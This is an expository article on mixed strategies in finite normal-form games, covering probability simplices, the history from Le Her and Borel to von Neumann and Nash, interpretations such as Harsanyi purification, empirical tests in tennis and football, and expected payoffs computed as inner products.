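# Mixed Strategies in Finite Games: Probability Simplices and Linear Expected Payoffs

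## Finite games and the reason to randomise

In game theory, a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's available options, and the player chooses at random according to those probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows the same hand loses to anyone who notices, but a player who shows each hand a third of the time, with no pattern, breaks even on average against any opponent. Like rock-paper-scissors, many games have no stable outcome when each player must pick a single option, but do have one when players may randomise.

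A finite game in normal form consists of a set of players, a finite list of options for each player, called pure strategies, and a payoff to each player for every combination of these strategies. All players choose at once, so nobody sees another's choice before making their own. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) describes player i's payoffs with a function that assigns a real number to every way of picking one pure strategy per player.

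A payoff measures how much a player wants an outcome, and it need not be money. Nachbar (2023) stresses in *Game Theory Basics I* that payoffs encode the choices a player would make, so a generous or spiteful player's payoffs already include that player's concern for the others. Economists call such numbers utilities. When chance affects the outcome, the player also needs a way to compare gambles. The usual one is expected value, which is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble that pays 3 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 3/4. Ranking gambles by expected value is an assumption about preferences. It fails for sums of money if the player dislikes risk, which is one reason to use utilities instead.

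A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) describes it as one in which no player can do better by switching alone. Two players who switched together might still both gain. An equilibrium is strict if every player's best response is unique, so that any player who switches alone gets a lower expected payoff.

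### Two running examples

The two-player example is a zero-sum game, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. One player picks a row and the other picks a column. The table gives the row player's payoff, and the column player's payoff is its negative.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

The row player therefore wants the two choices to match, preferably on the first option, and the column player wants them to differ.

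Suppose both players choose their first option. The row player receives 3, and the column player loses 3 but would lose nothing by moving to column 2. At row 1 and column 2, the row player receives 0 and would receive 1 by moving to row 2. At row 2 and column 2, the column player loses 1 and would lose nothing by moving to column 1. At row 2 and column 1, the row player receives 0 and would receive 3 by moving back to row 1. In each of the four cells one player would gain by switching, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

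Now suppose each player independently chooses the first option with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4. Row 1 yields 3 with probability 1/4, and row 2 yields 1 with probability 3/4, so each has an expected payoff of 3/4. Every mixture of the rows therefore has the same expected payoff, and the row player cannot gain by changing strategy. Likewise, the column player loses 3 with probability 1/4 in column 1 and 1 with probability 3/4 in column 2, so the expected loss is 3/4 either way. Each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

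The row player uses the row with the largest payoff, 3, only a quarter of the time because using it more often would lead the column player to avoid column 1. With equal odds on the two rows, for instance, the row player's expected payoff is 3/2 against column 1 but only 1/2 against column 2, so an opponent who knew those odds would always choose column 2. With probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, the expected payoff is 3/4 against either column, so the opponent cannot push it lower even by knowing the probabilities. A row player who commits to a single row is guaranteed only 0, because each row contains a 0.

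The equilibrium is not strict, however. As long as the column player keeps to 1/4 and 3/4, the row player does equally well with row 1, row 2 or any mixture, and so gains nothing by choosing the equilibrium probabilities. Those probabilities are the ones that leave the column player nothing to exploit. This is easier to see with the unequal prizes of 3 and 1 than in Matching Pennies, Apt's example of a game with no pure equilibrium. In that game two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. The stakes are symmetric, so the equilibrium odds are even.

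The construction in the example works for any finite game. Maschler, Solan and Zamir (2013), in *Mixed strategies*, define the mixed extension of a game as the game in which each player chooses a probability distribution over their pure strategies, independently of the others, and receives the resulting expected payoff. Each pure strategy remains available as the distribution that puts probability 1 on it.

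The three-player example differs in that its players have no conflict of interest. Each player chooses A or B. Choosing B gives a payoff of 1 whatever the others do. Choosing A gives a payoff of 4 if both of the others also choose A, and 0 otherwise. A is like joining a venture that succeeds only if everyone joins, and B is like staying in a safe job. The game is the same for every player, so one player's payoff table describes it in full.

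| Own choice | Both others choose A | One other chooses A | Neither chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This game has two equilibria in pure strategies, both strict. If all three players choose A, each receives 4 and would get 1 by switching alone. If all three choose B, each receives 1 and would get 0 by switching alone. The other six combinations are not equilibria, because in each of them at least one player chooses A while another chooses B, and the player choosing A would gain 1 by switching to B. Randomising is not needed for an equilibrium here, but the example uses it to show what happens to expected payoffs when a player faces the random choices of more than one opponent.

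### From Waldegrave to Nash

Card players ran into the circle of best responses long before game theory existed. Bellhouse and Fillion (2015), in *Le Her and Other Problems in Probability*, trace an argument over the card game Le Her through the letters of the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort, who printed part of the correspondence in 1713. In the game, a dealer, Pierre, gives one card to Paul and one to himself. Paul may exchange his card for Pierre's, and Pierre may then exchange the card he holds for one from the deck, though a king blocks either exchange. The higher card wins, and Pierre wins ties. Most decisions are obvious, but it is unclear whether Paul should exchange a seven and whether Pierre should exchange an eight.

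If both switch these cards, Paul wins with probability 2828/5525. He can raise this to 2834/5525 by holding the seven. Pierre should then hold the eight, which brings Paul's chance back to 2828/5525. Paul should respond by switching, which raises his chance to 2838/5525, and then Pierre should switch too. The differences are tiny, but the structure is the same as in the two-player example. The Abbé d'Orbais, a friend of Montmort's, saw that the reasoning was circular and concluded that the problem had no solution. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli thought that it did, and that both players should switch. An English gentleman named Waldegrave objected that Bernoulli had ignored "the probability of what the other will do", and arrived at a mixed strategy. The correspondents even considered using a bag of black and white counters to carry one out. On the figures above, if Paul switches the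 seven with probability 3/8, he wins with probability about 0.5125 whether Pierre holds or switches the eight.

The same letters describe Les Étrennes ("the gifts"), a game in which a father hides an odd or an even number of tokens in his hand and his son guesses which. A correct guess of "even" earns the son four silver coins, a correct guess of "odd" earns one, and a wrong guess earns nothing. The game differs from the two-player example only in having a payoff of 4 instead of 3. This lowers the balancing probability on "even" from 1/4 to 1/5, and the son can expect 4/5 of a coin.

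Waldegrave's solution applied only to one card game. The French mathematician Émile Borel proposed mixed strategies as part of a general theory in a short note of 1921. According to Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, Borel considered symmetric games, in which two players have the same options and the same prospects, and asked whether a player could choose probabilities that secure an even chance of winning no matter what the opponent does. He showed that this is possible with three pure strategies and doubted that it was possible with more. By 1923 he had found that it also works with five and thought it would probably work with seven, but he still expected it to fail for larger numbers. In 1926 he left the question open.

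John von Neumann (1928) gave the general answer in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Games of Strategy"). He first widened the range of games the theory could cover by treating a strategy as a complete plan, with a decision for every situation that might arise. Even a long game such as chess then reduces to a single simultaneous choice of plans. For two-player zero-sum games, he then compared the highest payoff that one player can guarantee with the lowest payoff to which the other can hold that player. In pure strategies the two may differ. In the example above, the row player can guarantee only 0, while the column player can hold the row player's payoff to 1 by always choosing column 2. These guarantees don't determine where the payoff falls between 0 and 1. Von Neumann proved that the two amounts are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game once both players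 may use mixed strategies. This result is the minimax theorem, and the common amount is called the value of the game, which is 3/4 in the example.

Von Neumann learned of Borel's notes only while correcting the proofs of his own paper. The question of credit came up a quarter of a century later, when the Econometric Society (1953) printed English translations of the notes in *Econometrica*, with an introduction by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who presented Borel as the initiator of the subject. Von Neumann granted that Borel had been first with the concept of a mixed strategy but replied that "there could be no theory of games on these bases without that theorem". According to Kjeldsen, the two men differed because Borel looked for a safe mixture for one player at a time, whereas von Neumann treated both players' choices together. Von Neumann had the stronger mathematical argument,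 because a general theory could not have rested on a concept that might have failed for games with nine options.

The minimax theorem covers two players with opposed interests, so it does not apply to the three-player example. For larger games, von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a theory around the coalitions that players might form. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, instead assumed that each player acts independently, and required only that every strategy be a best response to the others. He proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium in mixed strategies, for any number of players and whether or not their gains and losses cancel. The 1951 paper gave a fuller treatment and an improved proof, which obtains the equilibrium as a fixed point of a continuous map.

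Nachbar points out that the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot anticipated the idea of equilibrium in 1838, in a model of two competing firms. Nash's contribution to the idea was to define equilibrium independently of any particular model, so that the same definition applied to Cournot's firms, poker and any other game.

In two-player zero-sum games, as Nash noted, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem, and a given player gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium. In other games, which Nash's theorem also covers, a player's expected payoff can differ between equilibria. In the three-player example, every player gets 4 in one equilibrium and 1 in another, and the existence theorem gives no reason to expect the better one.

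## Building the space of mixed strategies and saying what a mixed strategy means

The probabilities in a mixed strategy can serve as the coordinates of a point, and the points for all of a player's mixed strategies form a geometric figure called a simplex. Its shape depends only on how many options the player has, not on the payoffs.

### The simplex

The row player in the two-player example has two options, so a mixed strategy is a pair (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the probability of row 1 and x₂ the probability of row 2. Neither number is negative, and they add up to 1. The pairs that meet these conditions form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Its ends are the two pure strategies, and its midpoint gives each row probability 1/2. The equilibrium strategy (1/4, 3/4) lies a quarter of the way from the row 2 end to the row 1 end.

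With three options, as in rock-paper-scissors, the mixed strategies form a triangle in three-dimensional space, with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The strategy that plays each option with probability 1/3 is at the centre. The probability of rock is the point's distance from the edge opposite the rock corner, as a fraction of the triangle's height. With four options, the mixed strategies form a tetrahedron. The lecture notes *Mixed Extensions* define the simplex for m options as the set of all vectors (x₁, …, xₘ) with no negative entries and a sum of 1. It has m − 1 dimensions because any m − 1 of the probabilities determine the remaining one.

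In 1951, Nash described mixed strategies as points in a simplex whose corners are the pure strategies. He added that the simplex is convex, which means the segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A player who tosses a fair coin to decide between two mixed strategies is therefore playing a third one, halfway between them. Suppose the choice is between mixing rock and paper equally, (1/2, 1/2, 0), and always showing scissors, (0, 0, 1). The player then shows rock a quarter of the time, paper a quarter and scissors half, which is the point (1/4, 1/4, 1/2).

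The support of a mixed strategy is the set of options to which it gives positive probability, and it determines which part of the simplex the strategy lies in. With three options, a strategy with one option in its support is a corner of the triangle, a strategy with two lies on an edge between corners, and a strategy with all three lies in the interior. The strategies that use only options from a given list make up a face of the simplex, which is itself a simplex. Three options allow seven supports, one for each corner, one for each edge and one for the interior. With m options there are 2ᵐ − 1 supports, so a player with ten options has 1,023.

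Since the last probability follows from the others, it is often convenient to leave it out. The row player's strategy then becomes a single number between 0 and 1, the probability of row 1. A player with three options can write down only x₁ and x₂, with x₁ + x₂ no greater than 1, and recover x₃ as 1 − x₁ − x₂. This loses no information but changes the shape. The original triangle is equilateral, with sides of length √2, while the two-coordinate version is a right triangle with two sides of length 1. Calculations that use distances or angles therefore depend on the choice of coordinates.

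When a player moves from one mixed strategy to another, the changes in the probabilities must add up to zero, because the total stays at 1. With three options, the direction (1, −1, 0) shifts probability from the second option to the first, and (0, 1, −1) shifts it from the third to the second. Every permitted direction is a combination of these two. The direction (1, 1, 1) is not permitted, because it would push the total above 1. Subtracting the average of a vector's entries from each entry turns any vector into a direction that keeps the sum fixed. For example, (3, 1, 2) has an average of 2 and becomes (1, −1, 0). At the boundary, probabilities that are already zero cannot fall, so a player at a corner can only move inwards or along an edge.

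### Putting the players together

Describing how everyone plays takes one mixed strategy from each player. In the two-player example, this takes two numbers, the probability of row 1 and the probability of column 1, so each combination of strategies is a point in a square. The four corners correspond to the four cells of the payoff table, and the equilibrium is the point (1/4, 1/4). In the three-player example, each player's probability of choosing A gives one coordinate, so the combinations fill a cube. The two strict equilibria, all A and all B, are at opposite corners. In any finite game, a combination consists of one point from each player's simplex, and each point can be chosen separately. The set of combinations is therefore the product of the simplices, and its dimension is the sum of their dimensions.

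Because the players choose independently, the probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities of their individual choices. At the equilibrium of the two-player example, the players choose row 1 and column 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Each of the two mismatched cells has probability 3/16, and the cell in row 2 and column 2 has probability 9/16. Weighting the row player's payoffs by these probabilities gives 3 × 1/16 + 1 × 9/16 = 3/4, which is the value of the game.

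Independence is a strong restriction. Two players with three options each can produce nine outcomes, and a joint distribution can assign these any probabilities that add up to 1, so the joint distributions form a simplex with 8 dimensions. The product of the two players' own simplices has only 2 + 2 = 4 dimensions. The other 4 describe how one player's choice can depend on the other's. The three-player example has eight outcomes, so its joint distributions have 7 dimensions, while the cube has 3.

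A shared coin gives the simplest example of dependent choices. Suppose two players see the same toss, and both choose their first option on heads and their second on tails. Each player uses each option half the time, and their choices always match. Independent players cannot achieve this, because if both use both options, all four outcomes have positive probability. Yet the shared coin's joint distribution is an even mixture of two outcomes, both choosing the first option and both choosing the second, and independent players can produce either one with certainty. Averaging each player's probabilities separately across these two outcomes would instead give two independent coin tosses. Because a mixture of independent distributions can be dependent, the independent distributions form a curved surface inside the simplex of joint distributions.

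In the three-player example, the difference changes which option a player should choose. A gives a payoff of 4 only if both other players choose A, while B always gives 1. In each row of the table below, each of the two opponents chooses A half the time.

| How the other two choose | Both choose A | Exactly one does | Neither does | Expected payoff of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
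| By one shared coin | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Always differently | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Against independent opponents, A and B have the same expected payoff. If the opponents share a coin, A's expected payoff is twice B's, and if they always differ, A's is zero. Knowing how often each opponent chooses A is therefore not enough to choose well. This problem arises only with two or more opponents, since a single opponent's probabilities determine the expected payoff of each option. The mixed extension avoids it by assuming that players randomize independently, whereas correlated equilibrium, a broader solution concept, allows for shared signals.

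### What the probabilities stand for

The geometry does not determine what it means for the row player to be at the point (1/4, 3/4). Game theorists interpret it in different ways, and disagree about whether anyone randomises.

In the most literal interpretation of a mixed strategy, the player uses a random device, such as the bag of counters that Montmort's correspondents considered for Le Her. This makes good sense in zero-sum games, where the equilibrium odds protect a player even from an opponent who knows them. The usual objection is that a player who expects the opponent to play the equilibrium gains nothing by using the equilibrium odds, and so has no reason to randomize. Protection is also a weaker reason to randomize in games without a direct conflict of interest.

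A player who uses a device must also be willing to obey it. A player who ranks gambles by expected payoff loses nothing by obeying, because the options in use are equally good. Phade and Anantharam (2020), in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, show that people who overweight small probabilities may not want to obey. In their example, Alice prefers a 34% chance of $20,000 to a 17% chance of $30,000. She likes a device that gives her the first gamble 16 times out of 17 and the second otherwise even more, because she overweights the small overall chance of $30,000. But if the device selects the second gamble, she wants to switch to the first. She can benefit from the mixture only by committing to it in advance, for instance by asking a trusted party to carry it out.

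Another account needs no randomising device and treats the probabilities as the other players' beliefs. The row player picks a row, for whatever reason, and 1/4 is the probability that the column player assigns to row 1. Nobody has to randomise, so there is no need to explain why a player would follow exact odds. Robert Aumann is the best-known defender of this view. According to Phade and Anantharam, he and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that mixed Nash equilibrium is an equilibrium in such beliefs, provided the players know enough about one another.

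The conditions are more demanding with three players. A mixed strategy is a single list of probabilities, so two players must hold the same beliefs about the third, even if they have had different experiences. Each must also believe that the other two choose independently. A player may reasonably think that the other two will probably make the same choice, without knowing which, but no point in the cube can represent that belief. The belief account also gives no direct prediction of how often players choose each option. If the column player believes that row 1 has probability 1/4, the row player may still choose it every time without contradicting the theory, as long as the column player doesn't know this.

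The probabilities can also describe a population. For example, a quarter of a large group of row players might always choose row 1 while the rest always choose row 2. A column player who meets one of them at random faces row 1 with probability 1/4 and row 2 with probability 3/4, although no individual mixes. Palacios-Huerta (2003) mentions this interpretation in *Professionals Play Minimax*, a study of penalty kicks, in which a football player faces changing opponents. He takes it from a textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, where the mixed equilibrium describes the steady state of a game that people play repeatedly against randomly selected opponents.

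The population account suits anonymous encounters better than a contest between two people who know each other. A column player who recognises someone who always chooses row 1 will choose column 2 and lose nothing. The proportion of people choosing each row can also drift, because both rows give the same expected payoff at the equilibrium.

### Harsanyi's private bonuses

Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, offered an account in which players choose definite options for reasons their opponents cannot see. Each player's payoffs include a small disturbance, perhaps a mood or a passing preference, whose size only that player knows. The player then has a clear best choice, but it looks random to an opponent who cannot observe the disturbance.

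In the two-player example, suppose that the row player receives a bonus s for choosing row 1, and the column player a bonus t for choosing column 1. The bonuses are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. Both players know this, but each sees only their own bonus before choosing. Let p be the overall probability that the row player chooses row 1, and q the overall probability that the column player chooses column 1.

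The row player now expects 3q + s from row 1 and 1 − q from row 2, and should choose row 1 whenever s is greater than 1 − 4q. The column player expects −3p + t from column 1 and −(1 − p) from column 2, and should choose column 1 whenever t is greater than 4p − 1. Both players therefore follow a cutoff rule, choosing the first option if the bonus is large enough and the second otherwise.

A bonus that is uniform between 0 and 0.1 exceeds a cutoff c in that range with probability 1 − 10c. Putting the two cutoffs into this formula gives

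p = 1 − 10(1 − 4q)

q = 1 − 10(4p − 1).

The solution is p = 431/1601, or about 0.269, and q = 371/1601, or about 0.232. The row player chooses row 1 when the bonus is above about 0.073, and the column player chooses column 1 when the bonus is above about 0.077. Each player strictly prefers one option and has no reason to randomize, except when a bonus falls exactly on its cutoff, which has probability zero.

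The probabilities fall on either side of 1/4 because each player's behaviour has to offset the other's bonus. The column player has an extra reason to choose column 1, so the row player must choose row 1 a little more often than before to make column 1 less attractive. The row player has an extra reason to choose row 1, so the column player must choose column 1 a little less often. If the largest possible bonus is e instead of 0.1, the same steps give

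p = (4 + 3e + e²) / (16 + e²)

q = (4 − 3e + e²) / (16 + e²).

With a maximum bonus of 0.01, the probabilities are about 0.252 and 0.248. As e shrinks towards zero, both tend to 1/4, the equilibrium probability in the original game.

Harsanyi's purification theorem extends this result to almost all finite games. Their mixed equilibria are limits of equilibria in which players with private information choose pure strategies. The exceptions have special payoffs. For example, a mixed equilibrium cannot be such a limit if it uses a strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, because a player would avoid that strategy if there were even a slight chance of the worse case.

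This account explains why a player would choose with particular odds, which the random device leaves unclear. The explanation relies on very small incentives. A row player with no bonus loses only 0.073 by choosing the wrong row, and this loss shrinks as the bonuses do. The players' bonuses must also be independent. If both depended on the weather, the players' choices would be correlated, and a point in the product of simplices could no longer describe their joint play. When the same people play repeatedly, each bonus must also change from round to round, or an opponent could infer it from past choices.

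### Do people mix?

If players use a device, come from a mixed population or respond to private bonuses, an observer can estimate their probabilities by counting how often they choose each option. When two players meet repeatedly in a zero-sum game, the theory predicts that all the options a player uses should succeed equally often and that the order of the choices should show no pattern. Either prediction can fail without the other. For example, someone who alternates between two options may use them in the right proportions and still be predictable.

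Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, tested both predictions on tennis serves. They treat each point as a zero-sum game in which the server aims left or right and the receiver leans left or right. In their numerical illustration, a server who aims left wins 58% of points if the receiver leans left and 79% if the receiver leans right. A server who aims right wins 73% and 49% respectively. If the receiver leans left two-thirds of the time, the server wins 65% of points in either direction. If the receiver leans each way half the time, serving left wins 68.5% and serving right wins 61%. Equal win rates for left and right serves are therefore evidence about how the receiver mixes.

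The data came from videotapes of ten long matches between top professional men. A server's chances may differ between the two sides of the court, so each match supplied four separate games, two for each server. The 40 games included 3,026 first serves to the left or right. Servers won 64% of the points that began with a left serve and 65% of those that began with a right serve. A test at the 5% level rejected equal success in one of the 40 games, though about two rejections would be expected by chance if the theory were true. However, the order of the serves did not fit the theory, because players switched direction too often, as people generally do when they try to produce a random sequence.

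Students in a laboratory did worse on both tests. Walker and Wooders applied them to an experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which 25 pairs played a simple card game 105 times. They rejected equal success for 10 of the 50 students and the absence of a pattern for 15. This supports the idea that experience and high stakes bring people closer to equilibrium, but the tennis sample was too small to establish it. Even if every receiver had leaned each way half the time instead of two-thirds and one-third, the main test would have had only a 0.58 probability of detecting the error.

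Penalty kicks resemble the theoretical game more closely, because the kicker and goalkeeper must move at almost the same moment and the outcome follows at once. Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, and tested the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who were each involved in at least 30. A goalkeeper's dive is visible, unlike a tennis receiver's lean, so Palacios-Huerta could estimate the payoffs and calculate the equilibrium. In equilibrium, these kickers would aim at the side less natural for their kicking foot 38.5% of the time, and they did so 40.0% of the time. The goalkeepers would choose that side 42.0% of the time, and they did so 42.3% of the time.

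The results for individual players were similar. At the 5% level, the tests rejected equal success rates for three of the 42 players and the absence of a pattern for two, when chance alone would produce about two rejections of each. Tests on 30 to 50 kicks can miss a mild tendency to switch, but a joint test across all 42 players found no sign of one either. Long gaps between penalties might make it easier to avoid a pattern, but Palacios-Huerta found the same result in shootouts, where the kicks follow one another quickly. A more serious problem is that the individual tests treat all of a kicker's penalties as the same game, even though each kicker faces many goalkeepers and the right odds may differ between them.

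*Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (Kovash and Levitt, 2009) reported evidence against minimax play in Major League Baseball and the National Football League. The earlier studies of professional sport could also be criticised for using samples too small to reveal moderate departures from equilibrium.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, met that criticism with 465,262 serves from 3,172 professional tennis matches, which the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system recorded between 2005 and 2009. They also devised a more powerful test of equal success. In a simulated sample about the size of the men's data, it had a 0.85 probability of detecting receivers who leaned left 65% of the time instead of two-thirds. Men still passed this test. On first serves from the right-hand side of the court, for instance, they won 65.0% of points when serving left and 64.7%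 when serving right. Because the test involves a random draw, the researchers ran it 10,000 times on the same data, and it rejected equal success for men's first serves only once.

For women's first serves, the test rejected equal success in about 45% of runs. The departures came from matches with lower-ranked receivers, while the data for higher-ranked receivers fitted the theory well. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that receivers who mix badly are at such a disadvantage against men's faster serves that few of them reach the top tournaments. This is a conjecture, but the difference by rank among women is consistent with the idea that skill brings players closer to equilibrium.

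The prediction that serves follow no pattern failed decisively for both men and women. Gauriot and colleagues estimate that after a serve to the right, a player who divides serves equally overall would serve right again with a probability of about 0.42 if male and 0.34 if female, compared with 0.5 in a random sequence. Higher-ranked men switched sides less excessively, but rank made no difference among women. An attentive receiver could exploit this pattern. Tennis professionals thus get the overall proportions roughly right, but the order of their serves is not random.

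Even the finding of equal success may depend on how researchers group the points. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) examined ten of the best male servers of 2010 to 2015, distinguished three serve directions instead of two, and separated ordinary points from those on which the server risked losing the game. For the ten players together, it rejected the combined prediction that all directions succeed equally often and that pressure does not change how often servers use each one. When the researchers ignored pressure, most of the departures from prediction were no longer statistically significant.

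John Isner, one of the strongest servers in tennis history, illustrates the pattern. On ordinary points from the left-hand side of the court, he won 72% of points with wide serves and 65% with serves down the middle, yet he served wide only 38% of the time and down the middle 56% of the time. Under pressure he served wide more often. This contradicts a model in which every point is a separate game with fixed payoffs. *Minimax Under Pressure* acknowledges that this isn't necessarily a mistake, because a serve may become less effective once the receiver gets used to it. In that case Isner had good reason to save his best serve for the most important points, and a fair test would need a model in which the choice on one point changes the payoffs on later points.

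## Computing expected payoffs as an inner product

The studies of tennis serves and penalty kicks compare how well each of a player's options does against the same opponents. The player's payoff vector lists these expected payoffs, one for each option, which makes the expected payoff of any mixture easy to calculate.

Suppose the column player in the two-player example chooses each column half the time. Row 1 then has an expected payoff of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and row 2 has one of 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the row player's payoff vector is (1.5, 0.5). If the row player chooses row 1 with probability 0.2 and row 2 with probability 0.8, the expected payoff is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives their inner product, written with angle brackets. Player i's expected payoff is therefore u_i = ⟨x_i, v_i⟩, where x_i is the player's mixed strategy and v_i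 is the payoff vector.

### Deriving the formula

Summing over every outcome gives the same answer, because the inner product is a rearrangement of that sum. The players choose row 1 and column 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the row player receives 3. They choose row 2 and column 2 with probability 0.4, and the row player receives 1. The payoff in the other two cells is 0, so the total is again 0.1 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7.

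With N players, the sum runs over every combination a = (a_1, …, a_N) of pure strategies:

u_i = Σ_a x_1(a_1) · x_2(a_2) ⋯ x_N(a_N) · u_i(a).

Here x_j(a_j) is the probability that player j chooses a_j. Because the players choose independently, the product of these probabilities is the probability of the combination. Each term contains exactly one of player i's own probabilities, and Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, group the terms accordingly. All the terms in which player i chooses option k share the factor x_i(k). Taking out that factor leaves

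v_i(k) = Σ_b P(b) · u_i(k, b),

where b runs over the combinations of the other players' options and P(b) is the product of their probabilities. This is the expected payoff of option k, and player i's own probabilities do not appear in it. Putting the factors back and adding over k gives

u_i = Σ_k x_i(k) · v_i(k) = ⟨x_i, v_i⟩.

In the three-player example, let x, y and z be the probabilities with which players 1, 2 and 3 choose A. Player 1 receives 4 from choosing A if both others choose A, which has probability yz, and always receives 1 from choosing B. The payoff vector is therefore v_1 = (4yz, 1), and the expected payoff is 4xyz + 1 − x. If x = 0.25, y = 0.8 and z = 0.5, the vector is (1.6, 1) and player 1's expected payoff is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.15.

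The three players have the same payoff rules but different vectors. At these probabilities, player 2's vector is (4xz, 1) = (0.5, 1) and player 3's is (4xy, 1) = (0.8, 1). A is the better option for player 1 but the worse one for players 2 and 3.

### Why the corners fix every other payoff

Nash noted in 1951 that the payoff function "has a unique extension" to mixed strategies that is linear in each player's strategy, and the formula gives that extension. Linear here means that if a player mixes two strategies in some proportion, the payoffs mix in the same proportion.

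The two-player example shows why there is only one such extension. Let x be the probability of row 1 and y the probability of column 1, so that the table gives the payoffs at the four corners of a square. If the column player always chooses column 1, the row player's payoff rises from 0 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 1, and linearity makes it 3x in between. Against column 2 it is 1 − x. Now fix x and let the column player move from column 2 to column 1. The payoff must follow a straight line from 1 − x to 3x, so it equals

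3xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 4xy − x − y + 1.

Each step had only one possible result. In the three-player example, the same procedure takes three steps, one for each player, and extends the eight corner payoffs to the whole cube. The weights are products of the players' probabilities, so Nash's requirement that payoffs be linear in each player's strategy already amounts to assuming that the players choose independently.

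Counting coefficients leads to the same conclusion. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) leaves out each player's redundant probability. The payoff is then a multilinear polynomial, meaning that no term multiplies two probabilities of the same player. With two players and two options each, the polynomial has the form a + bx + cy + dxy, and the table's four cells determine its four coefficients. With three players, there are eight of each.

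Without linearity, many other functions would match the payoff table. For example, adding x(1 − x) to the row player's payoff changes nothing at the corners but rewards the row player for randomising. Whether actual preferences rule out such a reward depends on whether they satisfy the independence axiom, an assumption about gambles.

### The payoff vector as a gradient

Because the payoff vector v_i does not depend on x_i, it is the gradient of u_i with respect to x_i, and each entry is the rate at which player i's expected payoff rises with the probability of the corresponding option. Chan, Jiang and colleagues call it the utility gradient in *Multilinear Games*. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2023) study learning rules that move a player's strategy in the direction of this gradient. Such rules treat the vector as externally given,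 as Zhang and colleagues point out, although the other players may be changing it in response.

A player's probabilities always sum to 1, so the effect of shifting probability between rows depends only on the differences between the vector's entries. With the vector (1.5, 0.5), moving 0.1 of probability from row 2 to row 1 raises the expected payoff by 0.1 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.1, from 0.7 to 0.8. This calculation is exact for a change of any size while the opponent's strategy stays fixed, because the expected payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities. For most functions, a gradient gives only an approximate result, even for small changes.

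Adding the same constant to every entry doesn't change the differences between entries. For example, adding 10 to each entry gives (11.5, 10.5), and every mixture of the rows earns 10 more than before, so the mixtures keep the same ranking. In the three-player example, subtracting 1 from both entries turns (4yz, 1) into (4yz − 1, 0), and the sign of 4yz − 1 alone determines whether A or B is better. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) uses this fact to assume that all payoffs are non-negative.

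The constant can depend on what the other players do. Suppose the row player receives an extra 10 whenever the column player chooses column 1. If the column player chooses each column with equal probability, the payoff vector changes from (1.5, 0.5) to (6.5, 5.5), and row 1 is still ahead by 1. Two such payoff functions are strategically equivalent in So and Ma's terminology. The row player is now better off by 5 with either row and cares much more about what the column player does, but has no reason to choose differently.

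### Where linearity stops

The payoff is linear in x and linear in y, but it is not linear in the two together. The row player's payoff in the two-player example can be rewritten as

u = 3/4 + 4(x − 1/4)(y − 1/4).

This surface is a saddle centred on the equilibrium at (1/4, 1/4). The payoff increases by 4t² if x and y both rise by t from there, and decreases by 4t² if one rises by t while the other falls by t. Each player controls only one coordinate, and the payoff is linear in that coordinate when the other is fixed.

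Because of the curvature, averaging the players' strategies does not average their payoffs. The row player receives 3 at row 1 and column 1, and 1 at row 2 and column 2, for an average of 2. If both players instead mix their two strategies independently with equal odds, the expected payoff is 1. If a shared coin toss chose between the two original outcomes, the expected payoff would be 2, because expected payoffs are linear in the joint distribution of outcomes.

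With a third player, the payoff vector is no longer linear in the opponents' strategies. Doubling both y and z from 1/2 to 1 raises the entry 4yz from 1 to 4, whereas with two players, doubling the opponent's probability on a column only doubles that column's contribution to each entry. With N players, u_i is a polynomial of degree N, and *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2021) gives this as one reason why games with many players are much harder to solve than games with two.

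### The cost of a full table

The other reason is the size of the full payoff table. If N players have m options each, there are mᴺ outcomes, and the table lists a payoff to each player in every one, for a total of N·mᴺ numbers. The three-player example needs 24. With 20 players and two options each, the table has about 21 million entries, although 20 numbers are enough to describe everyone's mixed strategies.

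Gemp and colleagues studied a game based on the seven-player board game Diplomacy, in which each player chooses one of 21 computer programs to play for them. The game has 1.8 billion outcomes and 12.6 billion payoffs. They estimate that solving a seven-player version with 888 options per player in the straightforward way would take longer than the current age of the universe.

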